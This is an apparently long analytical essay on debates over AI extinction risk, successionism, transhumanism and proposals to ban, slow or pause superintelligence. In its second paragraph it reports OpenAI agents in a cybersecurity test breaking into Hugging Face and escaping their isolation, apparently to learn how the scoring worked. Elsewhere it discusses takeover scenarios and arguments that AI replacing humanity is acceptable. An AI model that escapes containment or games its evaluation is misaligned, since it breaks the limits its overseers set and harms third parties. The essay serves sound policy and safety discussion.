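Even among the summit's attendees, answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent, with the middle half between 14 and 50. If we treat these as the risk of launching today, which is a stretch, we can compare the effects of forecasts and values. Raising the risk from 14 to 50 per cent lengthens the best wait by nine years for the person-affecting judge and twelve for the impersonal one. Switching from the person-affecting judge to the impersonal one lengthens it by more than 25 years at either figure. Yudkowsky's remark looks much weaker here, because for people with middling forecasts, the choice of values can matter more than the disagreement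 about the odds.

Real events might bring the forecasts closer together, but the incidents of 2026 have done so less than one might expect. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the scoring worked. This fits Yudkowsky's forecast, since the agents pursued a goal nobody had given them and got past the barriers meant to isolate them. It also fits Sandberg's, since one layer of protection failed but people discovered the attack and could investigate it. More had asked why different AIs would converge on the same bad behaviour. Hundreds of agents did, but they all came from one company, so they weren't the varied AIs he had in mind. An incident like this should have more effect on people without a settled view, such as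 the mathematician Timothy Gowers. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) gives his ignorance of the incident's "more disturbing aspects" as an example of why he had to start the essay again, though he remains very uncertain about the risk.

Gowers also shows that some decisions need little philosophy. He agreed to advise a new institute for mathematicians working on AI safety, reasoning that if they cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 per cent, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation, counting only people alive today. Someone who also cared about future generations would approve even more strongly, but people with either view would fund the institute.

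Irving says his 50 per cent estimate is not meant to be precise, and that it reflects several basic debates about AI that he expects to stay unresolved until it is too late to change course. If he is right, some disagreements will not be resolved in time even though they are about facts.

### Values inside the estimates

Some of the disagreement about probabilities is a disagreement about values, because people have to decide what counts as a catastrophe before they can estimate its chance. Two people could expect the same events and still report very different probabilities. One summit attendee put the chance of extinction below 10 per cent but thought there was a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Another would not call it disempowerment if human preferences, after reflection, still had a major influence on the future, even if no humans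 like us were around.

Someone concerned with people alive today and someone concerned with humanity's long-term potential should also use different probabilities. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has guessed that an AI takeover would kill about half of the people now alive and would have about a one in four chance of causing human extinction. If the chance of a takeover is 40 per cent, his guess implies that each person alive today has a 20 per cent chance of being killed by it. For someone who thinks humanity's potential depends on keeping control, the chance of existential catastrophe is 40 per cent.

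More's fear of a worldwide authoritarian regime also combines a forecast with a value judgment. Suppose a ban would cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points but add a 15 per cent chance of permanent tyranny. The ban is worthwhile if tyranny is half as bad as extinction, but it does more harm than good if tyranny is just as bad. More and Yudkowsky could agree on both probabilities and still disagree about how bad it would be to live under such a government.

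Sandberg came close to a deeper disagreement when he pointed out that natural selection, which favours whatever spreads its genes, had "totally lost control" of humans. He suggested that AI might likewise produce successors much richer than anyone intended. Yudkowsky replied that nature is also horrifying and that he did not want to bet on a blind process. Others would gladly take that bet. In *Debate with @lumpenspace (AI Accelerationist)*, Shapira talks to a man who sees a 30 per cent chance that superintelligence will supersede humanity and is fine with it. Yudkowsky could accept that forecast and still be appalled by the prospect.

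Four transhumanists are also a poor guide to how much everyone else's values differ. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out that many people, religious or not, want humanity to survive but do not want superintelligence or biological immortality, and may dislike that prospect almost as much as the end of the world. They could accept all of More's forecasts and still not want the future he hopes for.

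## Would it be a catastrophe if humans were replaced by their successors?

That depends on who the successors are and what happens to us. A longtermist and a transhumanist could both welcome a future in which people freely chose to become something better, and neither wants mindless machines to kill everyone. AI successionism, the view that AI replacing humanity could be acceptable or good, falls between these two cases. The man in Shapira's debate who was fine with superintelligence superseding humanity holds this view. Many transhumanists reject it because they hope to become posthuman themselves, not to be replaced by something else.

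### Three kinds of extinction

Humanity could disappear in different ways. An engineered virus might kill everyone and leave no successors. People might change themselves over many generations until biologists would no longer class their descendants as *Homo sapiens*. Or AI might replace us, either by killing us or by leaving us too little to survive on.

Humans could be replaced gradually, without any disaster. Suppose enhancement is safe, and in each generation a tenth of the families who have so far refused it choose it for their children. After 50 generations, or about 1,250 years, only one person in 200 would be unenhanced. Nobody would have died early or been forced to do anything, yet our species would be nearly extinct.

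Under Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk, the replacement of humans by posthumans would not in itself be a catastrophe. The definition covers the annihilation of "Earth-originating intelligent life", or a permanent and drastic loss of that life's potential, and posthumans would be intelligent life from Earth. Read literally, the definition would also count an AI built on Earth as such life. If that AI killed every human and founded its own civilisation, whether this was an existential catastrophe would depend on how good the civilisation was. Under a definition based on human extinction, such as the one Greaves and Tarsney use, it would be a catastrophe however good the civilisation was, unless "human" includes our successors.

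Staying human does not guarantee that we avoid catastrophe either. *Democratising Risk* quotes a later paper in which Bostrom wrote that permanently ruling out any transformation of human nature "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe".

Transhumanists who put individual choice first, as More does, judge such a replacement by whether people could decide for themselves and whether those who refused enhancement could go on living as they liked. AI successionists care mainly about how much value the successors would create.

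| Outcome | Bostrom's definition | Transhumanism centred on individual choice | AI successionism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans die out without heirs | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| Humans gradually become posthuman | No catastrophe if posthuman life is good | Success if people could refuse | Acceptable, though AI might do better |
| AIs with good lives displace humans against their will | Depends how good the AIs' civilisation is | Catastrophe | Acceptable or good |
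| AIs without consciousness displace humans | Catastrophe, if value requires consciousness | Catastrophe | Failure, for those who value consciousness |
| Humans stay as they are forever | Catastrophe | Catastrophe if someone imposed it | Failure |

Displacement by AIs with good lives is the hardest case. On a person-affecting view, it would be about as bad as the virus, because eight billion people would lose the rest of their lives, and the AIs' lives would not offset that loss, since the AIs would not otherwise have existed. On the impersonal view, the AIs' lives do count. If eight billion people each lost 40 years, the total loss would be 320 billion years of life, which a trillion digital minds with equally good lives would make up for in about four months.

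Adding up welfare therefore does not protect humans if they stand in the way of a much larger civilisation. A longtermist who opposes replacing them has to appeal to something else, such as people's rights or doubt that the AIs' lives would be good.

### The case for successors

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the best-known early case. He argued that intelligent machines would grow out of our culture, learn our skills and share our goals. We should therefore think of them as the children of our minds, and parents usually hope their children will surpass them.

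In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) compared the growth of computing power to evolution. He likened the best robots of the time to simple invertebrates, and expected them to match reptiles within a decade and later to learn like mammals. Elsewhere, he wrote that once robots could reason like people, humanity would have either produced a worthy successor or transformed itself into something new, depending on your point of view. Moravec therefore did not sharply distinguish between humans becoming posthuman and being replaced by machines.

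He was fairly cheerful about everyone else's future. The Futurist (1999) reported that he expected humanity to enjoy a long, idyllic retirement from about 2050, with robots doing all the work, though they might treat us like pets or animals in a nature reserve. In a 1995 Wired interview, which Elon University keeps in a collection of predictions, he had gone further and said he expected machines to eliminate humans gently and remember us kindly.

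Comparing AI successors to our children works only if they inherit what we care about. A child brought up by loving parents usually ends up caring about much of what they care about, but an AI could acquire all our skills without acquiring our goals. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a researcher at a major AI company who was content for humans not to survive, because AIs have learned from human writing and so the human spirit would live on. But AIs could learn a great deal about us from that writing without coming to share our values.

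The researcher was attending a symposium on "worthy successors" at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Its organiser, the AI market researcher Dan Faggella, said that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and compared it to a flame that humanity carries. If AI could carry the flame further, and have blissful experiences that we can't imagine, he thought we should let it. His argument doesn't depend on inheritance. Vox reported that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, and that the audience applauded loudly.

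Some successionists also accuse their opponents of prejudice. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called Elon Musk a "speciesist" in 2015 for objecting to digital minds taking over. Transhumanists typically agree with Page's premise that a machine with a mind like ours would matter as much as we do. But mattering equally doesn't give anyone a right to take another's place, just as your neighbour has no right to your house, even if she would enjoy it more.

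Musk has since moved closer to Page, at least in his choice of words. In 2014, according to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, he hoped that we weren't "just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's operating system.) On 5 October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

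*Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) collects some of the reactions to Elon Musk's post comparing humanity to a bootloader. The AI critic Gary Marcus took the post to mean that the world's richest man was ready to replace humans with machines. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) was more restrained and noted that Musk still had concerns about AI safety. Musk's one sentence doesn't settle what he meant. A bootloader hands over control and stops running, but nobody deletes it, so the metaphor fits a loss of power better than it fits extinction.

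Many people who would be horrified by extinction seem ready to accept that loss of power. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes someone building AI at a large company who saw no alternative to permanent rule by a superintelligence, which he hoped would be kind. He didn't prefer this outcome, but he thought it much better than everyone dying. The blogger Scott Alexander has gone further. According to *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026), he wrote that if a superintelligence had godlike intelligence and benevolence, we should just ask it to arrange the universe as it saw fit.

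Alexander's proposal follows almost trivially from his premise, since a perfectly benevolent ruler would by definition use its power well. His argument gives much less support to handing control to any AI that people could build. If that AI were slightly less benevolent than people had thought, nobody could take the power back.

### Inflicted or chosen

In the same interview with Wired, Moravec said that progress is "inflicted on people" just as natural evolution is. He was describing how he thought the world works, but many people dislike succession because it would be inflicted on them. A person could at least choose to join the posthumans, but nobody could opt out of being replaced. Häggström objects to launching superintelligence without the world's consent for the same reason.

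The computer scientists Ben Goertzel and Hugo de Garis, who debated each other in 2026, have both written books about what happens when people disagree on this question. De Garis's *The Artilect War* (2005) predicts that billions will die in a conflict between "Cosmists", who want to build godlike machines, and "Terrans", who would fight to stop them. Goertzel's *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010) is far more hopeful. He expects humans to merge with technology and promises an indefinite lifespan to those who choose to give up their biological bodies.

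Goertzel's version passes the test of individual choice only if people can actually choose to stay behind. At the New York symposium, a biologist told Vox's reporter that AI should direct its own evolution and ours, and that only a select group of humans would make it through. People who expect to be left out have good reason to side with the Terrans.

Torres claims that nearly all of the world's 8.3 billion people oppose a takeover by AI or digital posthumans. Nobody has polled the whole world on this, but there are polls of Americans. In November 2026, Teslo's *Building an unpopular world* (2026) reported a Blue Rose Research survey of just over 2,000 people, who did not find Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia appealing. In February 2026, the Future of Life Institute surveyed 1,004 likely voters. Eighty per cent preferred humans in charge with strong oversight, 10 per cent preferred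 fast and lightly regulated AI, and the rest weren't sure. The institute campaigns on this issue, and according to its *New Poll* (2026), voters chose between pairs of opposing statements. The wording probably increased the majority, but only a very large bias could produce a result of eight to one.

A successionist can reply that no generation consents to what comes after it. People in the Middle Ages would have been appalled by much of what we do, and few of us think they should have had a veto over it. This is a good answer to someone who wants future people to share our values, but it doesn't justify killing anyone, because medieval people lived out their lives and left the world to their own descendants.

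A view can be unpopular or have a suspicious origin and still be true. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit suggests that successionism spreads because the dangers of AI are painful to think about. People who work on the technology can relieve this discomfort by deciding that our replacement would be a good thing, which is easier if they already have a low opinion of humanity. This may well explain why someone in an AI laboratory finds the view attractive, but it doesn't refute Faggella, who could point out that his critics have an equally strong motive for believing that humans are irreplaceable.

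### Would the successors have anything worth having?

Faggella's argument depends on AIs being conscious, and nobody knows how to tell whether they are. AIs can describe feelings, but they learned from people who describe feelings, which makes their descriptions weak evidence. Bostrom has worried since his 2002 paper about the possibility that competition might favour minds with no inner life. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he described a future with dazzling technology but no one to enjoy it as a Disneyland without children.

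The case for replacing humans quickly fails if their successors might not be conscious. If a civilisation of unconscious AIs would be worthless, Bostrom's argument about extinction applies here too, and raising the chance that the successors are conscious by one percentage point would justify millions of years of delay. People who want to fill the universe with bliss should therefore be among those most willing to wait.

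Guillaume Verdon, the successionist physicist who founded effective accelerationism, wants to develop advanced AI as fast as possible, and has written that his movement "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". He speaks of having faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems. If only intelligence mattered, he could ignore whether those systems are conscious, but then it is hard to see why anyone should care whether the universe becomes more intelligent.

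Conscious successors could still lead lives of little value. They might be miserable, or spend eternity content with some trivial task, as in a "shriek", where a posthuman world realises only a small part of what was possible. They could also be happy but indifferent to friendship, beauty or anything else we would recognise as an achievement. Utilitarians who value only happiness could count that as a success, but many other people would feel that something important had been lost.

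In the Vox article, Sigal Samuel argues that value is always value to someone, and that "we're valuable to us", so it makes no sense to say from some cosmic vantage point that another species is worth more. This gives humans an excellent reason to hold on to their lives. But it gives the AIs the same reason if they are conscious, so it supports living alongside them more than never creating them.

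In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) distinguishes a "coexistence view", on which ordinary humans remain after posthumans arrive, from a "replacement view", on which ordinary humans disappear. Torres thinks coexistence with posthumans of any kind is a fantasy and argues that it would turn into replacement, because ordinary humans would be useless to the posthumans and would use up resources the posthumans wanted.

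Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so a posthuman civilisation that could capture the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving us the planet. But the posthumans would still have to care about us at least a little, since humans have exterminated many species that they could have saved with almost no effort. There is some hope of this if our successors began as people, but the prospect is more worrying if they began as AIs that nobody had managed to align.

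### Improving humans first

One way to get successors who care about us is to enhance or copy existing people. People could use drugs, implants or genetic selection to become more intelligent before anyone built a superintelligence. They could also emulate a brain by preserving it, scanning it in fine detail, reconstructing its cells and connections in software, and running the result on a computer. If it worked, the copy would think and feel much as the original person did.

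Yudkowsky likes the idea of enhancing or uploading humans because, as he said in the January 2026 debate, many people start out friendly. Nobody would have to write down everything people care about and get a machine to learn it, and these enhanced or uploaded people might then solve alignment.

Sandberg sees the same promise but is much keener on where it could lead, and Farsight's *Treacherous Utopia* describes him as a firm believer in an eventual "postbiological existence". In 2008 he and Bostrom wrote a technical roadmap for brain emulation. In 2013 he and Peter Eckersley published *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, in which they tentatively concluded that having the technology sooner would be safer. Computers would be slower then, so emulated people would think more slowly at first and the rest of us would have more time to adjust. They also warned that much would depend on computer security,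 since anyone who could steal enough computing power could run an army of copies.

For most people, enhancement would also have the advantage of continuity. A woman who became a little cleverer each year could stop whenever she disliked the result. It is less clear that uploading preserves the person. If a scan destroyed her brain and an identical mind woke up in a computer, some philosophers would say that she had survived, and others would say that she had died and the upload was a copy. Someone who takes the second view would think that machines had replaced humans in a world of uploads, however human the uploads seemed.

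Genetic selection is slow. Carl Shulman and Bostrom estimated in 2014 that choosing the best of ten embryos could raise IQ by about 11.5 points, on favourable assumptions about the genetics. The children would need more than twenty years to grow up and become researchers. On Bostrom's figures, about 40 per cent of the people now alive would die in the first twenty years. Anyone who shares Yudkowsky's forecast would gladly accept the wait despite those deaths, but someone who put the risk from AI at a few per cent would not.

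Emulation has risks of its own, and humanity might still face superintelligence afterwards. If launching a superintelligence today would carry a 20 per cent risk, and developing emulation first would add a 5 per cent risk, then emulation lowers the total risk only if the emulated researchers can cut the later risk below about 16 per cent. Research on emulation might also produce brain-like AI before it produced a faithful copy of anybody. Such an AI would use some of our brain's methods without necessarily having our values, and might be no safer than the systems people are building now.

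Others hope to merge with AI as it develops, without waiting for enhanced humans to make it safe. According to Torres, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has argued that merging is our only way to survive superintelligence, and has signed up with a company that plans to preserve his brain so that it can be digitised. Merging would offer little protection if the AI were dangerous before the merger was complete.

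### One ideology or several?

Torres sees the disagreement between transhumanists and AI successionists as a family dispute about which kind of extinction is best. Other critics also treat longtermism and transhumanism as a single outlook. Cremer and Kemp, the most careful of them, say that a "techno-utopian approach" has shaped the study of existential risk since Bostrom's first papers, and that this approach rests on transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. They argue that anyone who holds all three will see an overwhelming duty to secure a posthuman future, by exceptional means if necessary.

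Cremer and Kemp object that few people believe all this. Only 23.6 per cent of philosophers in one survey were consequentialists, and total utilitarians are a small part of that group. Of the 760 members who replied to a World Transhumanist Association survey in 2007, 90 per cent were men, and the median age was in the early thirties. Cremer and Kemp also doubt that many people would put permanent stagnation, however fair and sustainable, in the same category as a nuclear war that kills everyone. They recommend studying how humanity might die out separately from which futures would be best.

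They accept that a rare view can be correct, but they object to a small group building its own values into a field that affects everyone. This objection applies especially to succession. A definition that leaves open whether our replacement by AI would be a catastrophe is a poor basis for public policy, since most voters would not regard the question as open.

Gebru and Torres go much further. Their acronym TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, summarises their argument that the drive to build AGI comes out of the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics movement. They say that the same racism, ableism and other prejudices remain common among those building AGI, and that these people talk about safety and benefiting humanity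 to avoid accountability. The abstract of their paper, reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, adds that AGI is too undefined to test properly, unlike a system designed for a particular purpose.

That last point holds whatever one thinks of the history. The link to eugenics is harder to assess. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was a prominent eugenicist, and anyone who ranks lives by intelligence invites the comparison. Torres quotes Yudkowsky wondering whether humans are "kind of too sad in some ways" to keep around. But governments that decided who could have children committed the worst crimes of eugenics, and More's emphasis on personal choice would forbid such decisions. The charge is stronger against successionists, who would let a supposedly superior kind of being replace an inferior one without its consent.

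Gleiberman's claim is about tactics, and her best evidence is a 2002 strategy document in which James Hughes urged transhumanists to drop their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and stress safety, equality and government action. She argues that they then presented their aims as a humanitarian mission, first promising to save the 100,000 people who die of ageing every day and later to prevent extinction. In her view, admitting the dangers of AI was a form of "inoculation" that protected the project from its critics.

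Hughes did recommend a change of message, but he also believes in what he recommended and has spent decades arguing for regulation and equal access. The theory of inoculation is hard to test. If both praising AI and warning against it count as promoting it, nothing transhumanists say could be evidence against the theory.

The best reply to all these critics is that longtermism doesn't depend on a posthuman future. The standard argument relies on the number of future people, and Greaves and Tarsney give 10¹⁶ as a typical low estimate. Ordinary humans could reach that total without leaving Earth or changing their bodies if ten billion people were born every century for a hundred million years.

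No species is likely to stay the same for so long, so even this future would contain successors of some kind. But they would arise through natural evolution, and nobody would have to think that posthumans were an improvement. Cremer and Kemp respond, more convincingly, that reasons to prevent extinction don't amount to a case for strong longtermism. They find the non-utilitarian case for it weak so far. Someone can accept that and still agree with Greaves and Tarsney that a few people should put far more effort into reducing the risks.

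Brennan thinks that the TESCREAL label describes something real. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delay causes deaths, but both assume that human minds aren't unique and that our descendants should spread through space. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would seem to a medieval peasant to agree about nearly everything because both believe in elections and free speech. But not everyone who takes part in the conversation holds all seven beliefs. Sandberg told Farsight that he was probably one of the few people who fit every letter of the acronym.

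Sandberg is enthusiastic about posthumanity but far from wanting an AI takeover. He told the magazine that we don't know what lives people may want, so we should keep the future open by preventing extinction, permanent totalitarianism and the locking in of any one set of values. Giving a single AI control of the universe would close off those possibilities.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

In March 2026 a coalition of churches, unions, campaigners and AI researchers published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). More than 900 individuals and 313 organisations have since signed it. The signatories include Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, and two political opponents, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice.

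The preamble criticizes an "influential fringe" that "advocates altering or replacing humanity itself". The word "altering" extends the criticism beyond successionists to transhumanists. Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, quotes one supporter, Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, accusing Silicon Valley and the American government of a "transhumanist project to supplant the human person".

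The 33 principles are milder than the preamble. They require that humans stay in control of AI and that nobody use it to permanently limit humanity's future options, but none of them forbids longer lives or greater intelligence. A transhumanist such as Hughes could support most of them while disliking the preamble.

The declaration also fits poorly with the theory that concern about existential risk is a front for transhumanism. The Future of Life Institute, which has been part of the existential-risk field since 2014, announced it and is spending up to $8 million on an accompanying campaign. Cremer and Kemp point out that the institute began with $10 million from Musk.

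One of the signatories' principles is that no AI should have legal personhood, and that nobody should design an AI that would deserve it. Faggella's worthy successor would surely deserve personhood, so under this principle nobody should build one. If an emulated human brain counts as an AI system, the principle would seem to rule that out too, and emulation is one of the routes that Yudkowsky and Sandberg hope would lead to safety.

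## Should advanced AI be banned, slowed or built quickly?

Nearly everyone with a serious proposal would slow advanced AI in some circumstances and build it in others. They disagree about how dangerous the next few years of development will be and whether any government could enforce a delay without doing more harm than the AI would. The Pro-Human AI Declaration would permanently rule out some kinds of AI, but most other proposals are about when to build superintelligence and who should decide.

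### A worldwide ban

Yudkowsky and Soares make the strictest proposal, a treaty that would ban advanced AI everywhere with no end date. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* describes the ban as also covering research into better algorithms and the computing infrastructure that advanced AI needs.

Without a ban on research, the treaty would gradually stop working. Suppose training a dangerous system takes 100,000 of today's best chips, and better algorithms halve that number every year. Inspectors could find a site with 100,000 chips by its electricity use. After ten years, a developer would need only about 100 chips, which would fit in a small room.

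Yudkowsky and Soares think that anyone who built superintelligence with today's methods would almost certainly kill everyone, and their treaty, which has no end date, follows fairly directly from that forecast. Someone who put the danger at 10 per cent might also want a moratorium, but would need a further reason to leave it open-ended. Yudkowsky and Soares do seem to expect the moratorium to end eventually. Bostrom notes that they suggest genetically engineering a team of extremely intelligent people to help the world through the transition.

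Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, would stop earlier, at AGI, and build AI that remains a human tool. His plan includes accounting for computing power, tiered safety standards, and strict liability for AGI, which would make developers pay for harm even if they had not been careless.

For anyone who hopes that AI will cure ageing, a lot depends on whether specialised AI tools could find the cure without AGI. If they could, and Bostrom agrees that they might, living people would lose fairly little from closing the path to AGI. If only AGI could find the cure, most people now over 60 would probably die before it was found.

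### Not until it is safe

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a much shorter proposal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories want to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports going ahead. When the blogger Mowshowitz explained why he had signed, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the statement had more than 32,000 signatories, including Hinton, Bengio, Bannon and Rice. In the institute's own polling, 64 per cent of people agreed with the statement and 5 per cent supported the status quo.

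Mowshowitz reads the statement as applying only to work that might plausibly produce a superintelligence. He points out that the loudest critics do not expect anyone to build one in the next few years, so by their own forecast the prohibition would hardly restrict anything for now.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, called the statement counterproductive and silly. He argued that without global coordination someone would build superintelligence soon after it became possible, and that coordination strong enough to prevent this would be worse. As Mowshowitz understands him, such coordination would mean a global organisation with almost unchecked power. Ball also disliked the safety condition. He said he would have kept quiet about a permanent ban, but he couldn't see how research would proceed under a ban that lasted until somebody proved superintelligence safe. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI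 researcher who signed the statement, was surprised because he had assumed the condition was a concession to people like Ball.

Ball found a real problem with the prohibition. Researchers may need to study systems close to superintelligence to show that it would be safe, and the prohibition might forbid this. Expert opinion is also so divided that a few respected pessimists could prevent a consensus for decades. One of Mowshowitz's readers doubted that any technology since fire had ever met both conditions. Mowshowitz himself doesn't think anyone can prove a superintelligence safe. He thinks the risk can only be reduced to an acceptable level, so a transhumanist who signed would be wise to ask what level is acceptable.

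Supporters replied that people can agree on a goal before they have a plan. Max Tegmark, who also co-founded the institute, said that campaigners rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that limits on child labour are far easier to put into practice. He was right, partly because one country can ban child labour without waiting for the others, while a country that gave up superintelligence on its own would still be exposed to systems built elsewhere.

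### Getting ready to slow down

By July 2026 Ball was working at OpenAI, and he signed a letter about slowing AI. The letter, which Mowshowitz reprints in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, had 1,224 signatures from employees of the leading AI companies. The signatories wrote that the companies may be close to automating AI research, after which progress could outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the American government to support international work on the technical and political means to "deliberately pace the frontier".

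The signatories wanted the ability to steer and hold back AI development when safety requires it, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Carlsmith (2026) calls this ability "capability restraint" in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He lists it alongside progress in making AI safe and the ability to judge how dangerous AI is, though knowing the danger helps a company little if it has no way to stop.

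This distinction helps explain why Ball rejected the 2025 statement but signed the 2026 letter. He said he did not know whether or when slowing down would be necessary, but that having no plan for it would be negligent. He also no longer thought coordination had to start with the whole world, and believed an agreement between the United States and China would be enough at first.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Amodei signed it. By one count, the signatories made up nearly 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. The signatories' views varied widely. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. A colleague who posts as viemccoy opposed stopping, promised to fight any permanent pause, and told accelerationist followers that they were all "on the side of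 eliminating death and disease". At least one signatory therefore supported both a temporary slowdown and the central transhumanist goal.

Soares thought the letter was decent by the standards of 2024 but played down the danger. The signatories wrote that a better future "is not guaranteed". He compared them to engineers who announce that a bridge could improve people's commutes while disagreeing about whether its chance of collapsing is 2 per cent or 90 per cent. Mowshowitz agreed that this was the letter's weakest sentence, but thought fewer people would have signed a stronger version. Mowshowitz had previously opposed forcing companies to slow down because he thought the available tools were poor and it was too early. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, he thought OpenAI in particular might have to halt some of its work.

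In September Amodei went further than the letter. *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (Goertzel, 2026) reports that Amodei published an essay calling on the leading companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. Altman and Musk quickly added their names, Hassabis of Google DeepMind did so more cautiously, and the White House pushed back. Goertzel's title suggests that he thinks the slowdown was meant to fail. One way to test that suspicion is to see whether the companies release fewer or less capable models than they could have.

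Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises his reasoning that China could otherwise steal a superintelligence partway through its development, which would make it too risky for American companies to slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. Christiano, speaking for himself, sees a one in three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, adds that he expects a 50 per cent chance of disaster if companies go as fast as they can.

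Kokotajlo and his colleagues set out a longer plan in *AI 2040: Plan A*. In this scenario, as Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China make a deal that each can verify, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. The years before then are spent solving alignment, spreading the technology's power widely and keeping everything reversible, while the economy still grows extremely fast.

Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027 without such a deal, so his plan would delay it by about 13 years. On Bostrom's figures, 28 per cent of the people now alive would die in that time. If research removes a tenth of the risk each year, that delay suits someone who counts only existing people and puts the risk of an immediate launch at 73 per cent. It also suits a longtermist who puts that risk at only 4 per cent and faces a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year. People with very different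 estimates of the risk could therefore support the same treaty.

### A short pause at the end

Bostrom's slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that any delay should come after AGI has arrived. In his models, that delay is mostly limited to months or a few years. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares three ways of arranging such a pause.

Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading company to pause until a competitor catches up, which requires no new agency to enforce. But the pause would be short, because he says the leader is now only a few months ahead. He also says it isn't clear who the leader is. If AGI carried a 50 per cent risk on arrival, three months of safety progress on his typical schedule would reduce that to 37 per cent, and the 16-month pause that his model recommends would reduce it to 26 per cent.

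A national moratorium could last longer, but governments might exempt their own military projects or keep the moratorium after it stopped being useful. Rules that allow AGI once it meets a safety standard might be better in theory, though Bostrom doubts that anyone could write the standard precisely enough. An international prohibition would leave fewer gaps, which would make it the most likely to become permanent. If the race is close, he suggests a more limited deal in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed time and perhaps let inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

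In *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, Decker (2026) opposes the campaigners who want careful companies to stop at once, whatever their rivals do. He argues that delays and extra monitoring are expensive, so only a company with a lead and some market power can afford them. If the leaders stopped now, less cautious companies would catch up. Bostrom's reasoning about leads supports the same conclusion, because a company can use up its lead only once and would gain more safety by doing so later. But a company that saves its lead has to recognise when to use it, and competitors will give it reasons to wait a little longer.

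### Defences first

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum and would like to see an end to ageing, wants to speed up some technologies much more than others. He favours those that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, such as better vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure software. He called this approach "d/acc" in his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, where the *d* stands for defensive, decentralised or differential.

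The idea resembles the differential technological development that Bostrom proposed in 2002, but Buterin puts much more weight on spreading power out. He fears both AI itself and a world government or single company taking control in the name of safety. Bostrom thought a single decision-maker at the top might be the only protection against some disasters.

Both longtermists and people who care only about the living can support defensive technology, since cleaner air would prevent ordinary infections as well as engineered plagues. It is less clear how much defensive technology would help against a hostile superintelligence, which could look for whatever the defenders had missed. Refitting the world's buildings would also take longer than the year that Christiano is worried about.

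Buterin seems to accept this. His main worry is centralised power, but in January 2025 he wrote that he would start with legal liability and that, if this wasn't enough, governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Chips in large data centres would need regular authorisation from several international bodies to keep running. This would be one of the tools that the employees asked for 18 months later.

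### Few restrictions

Max More would rather rely on liability and insurance than on an AI regulator. He expects this to slow AI development somewhat, so he is not among those who want AI built as quickly as possible whatever the consequences.

Effective accelerationists such as Verdon come closer to that. Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023, holds that slowing AI will lead to deaths and that letting people die whom AI could have saved is "a form of murder". On this view, developers should be left alone. But the value of life supports that policy only if AI is likely to save many people soon, unlikely to kill many more, and safer under competition than under supervision.

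If people who delay a cure can be accused of murdering those it would have saved, people who rush a dangerous system can be accused of murdering those whom waiting would have saved. Which group causes more deaths depends on the size of the risk, and the accusation doesn't help to estimate that.

### Who would enforce a ban?

In March 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even in countries that had never joined the international agreement he proposed. He also thought nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. Bostrom had made a similar argument about nanotechnology in 2002.

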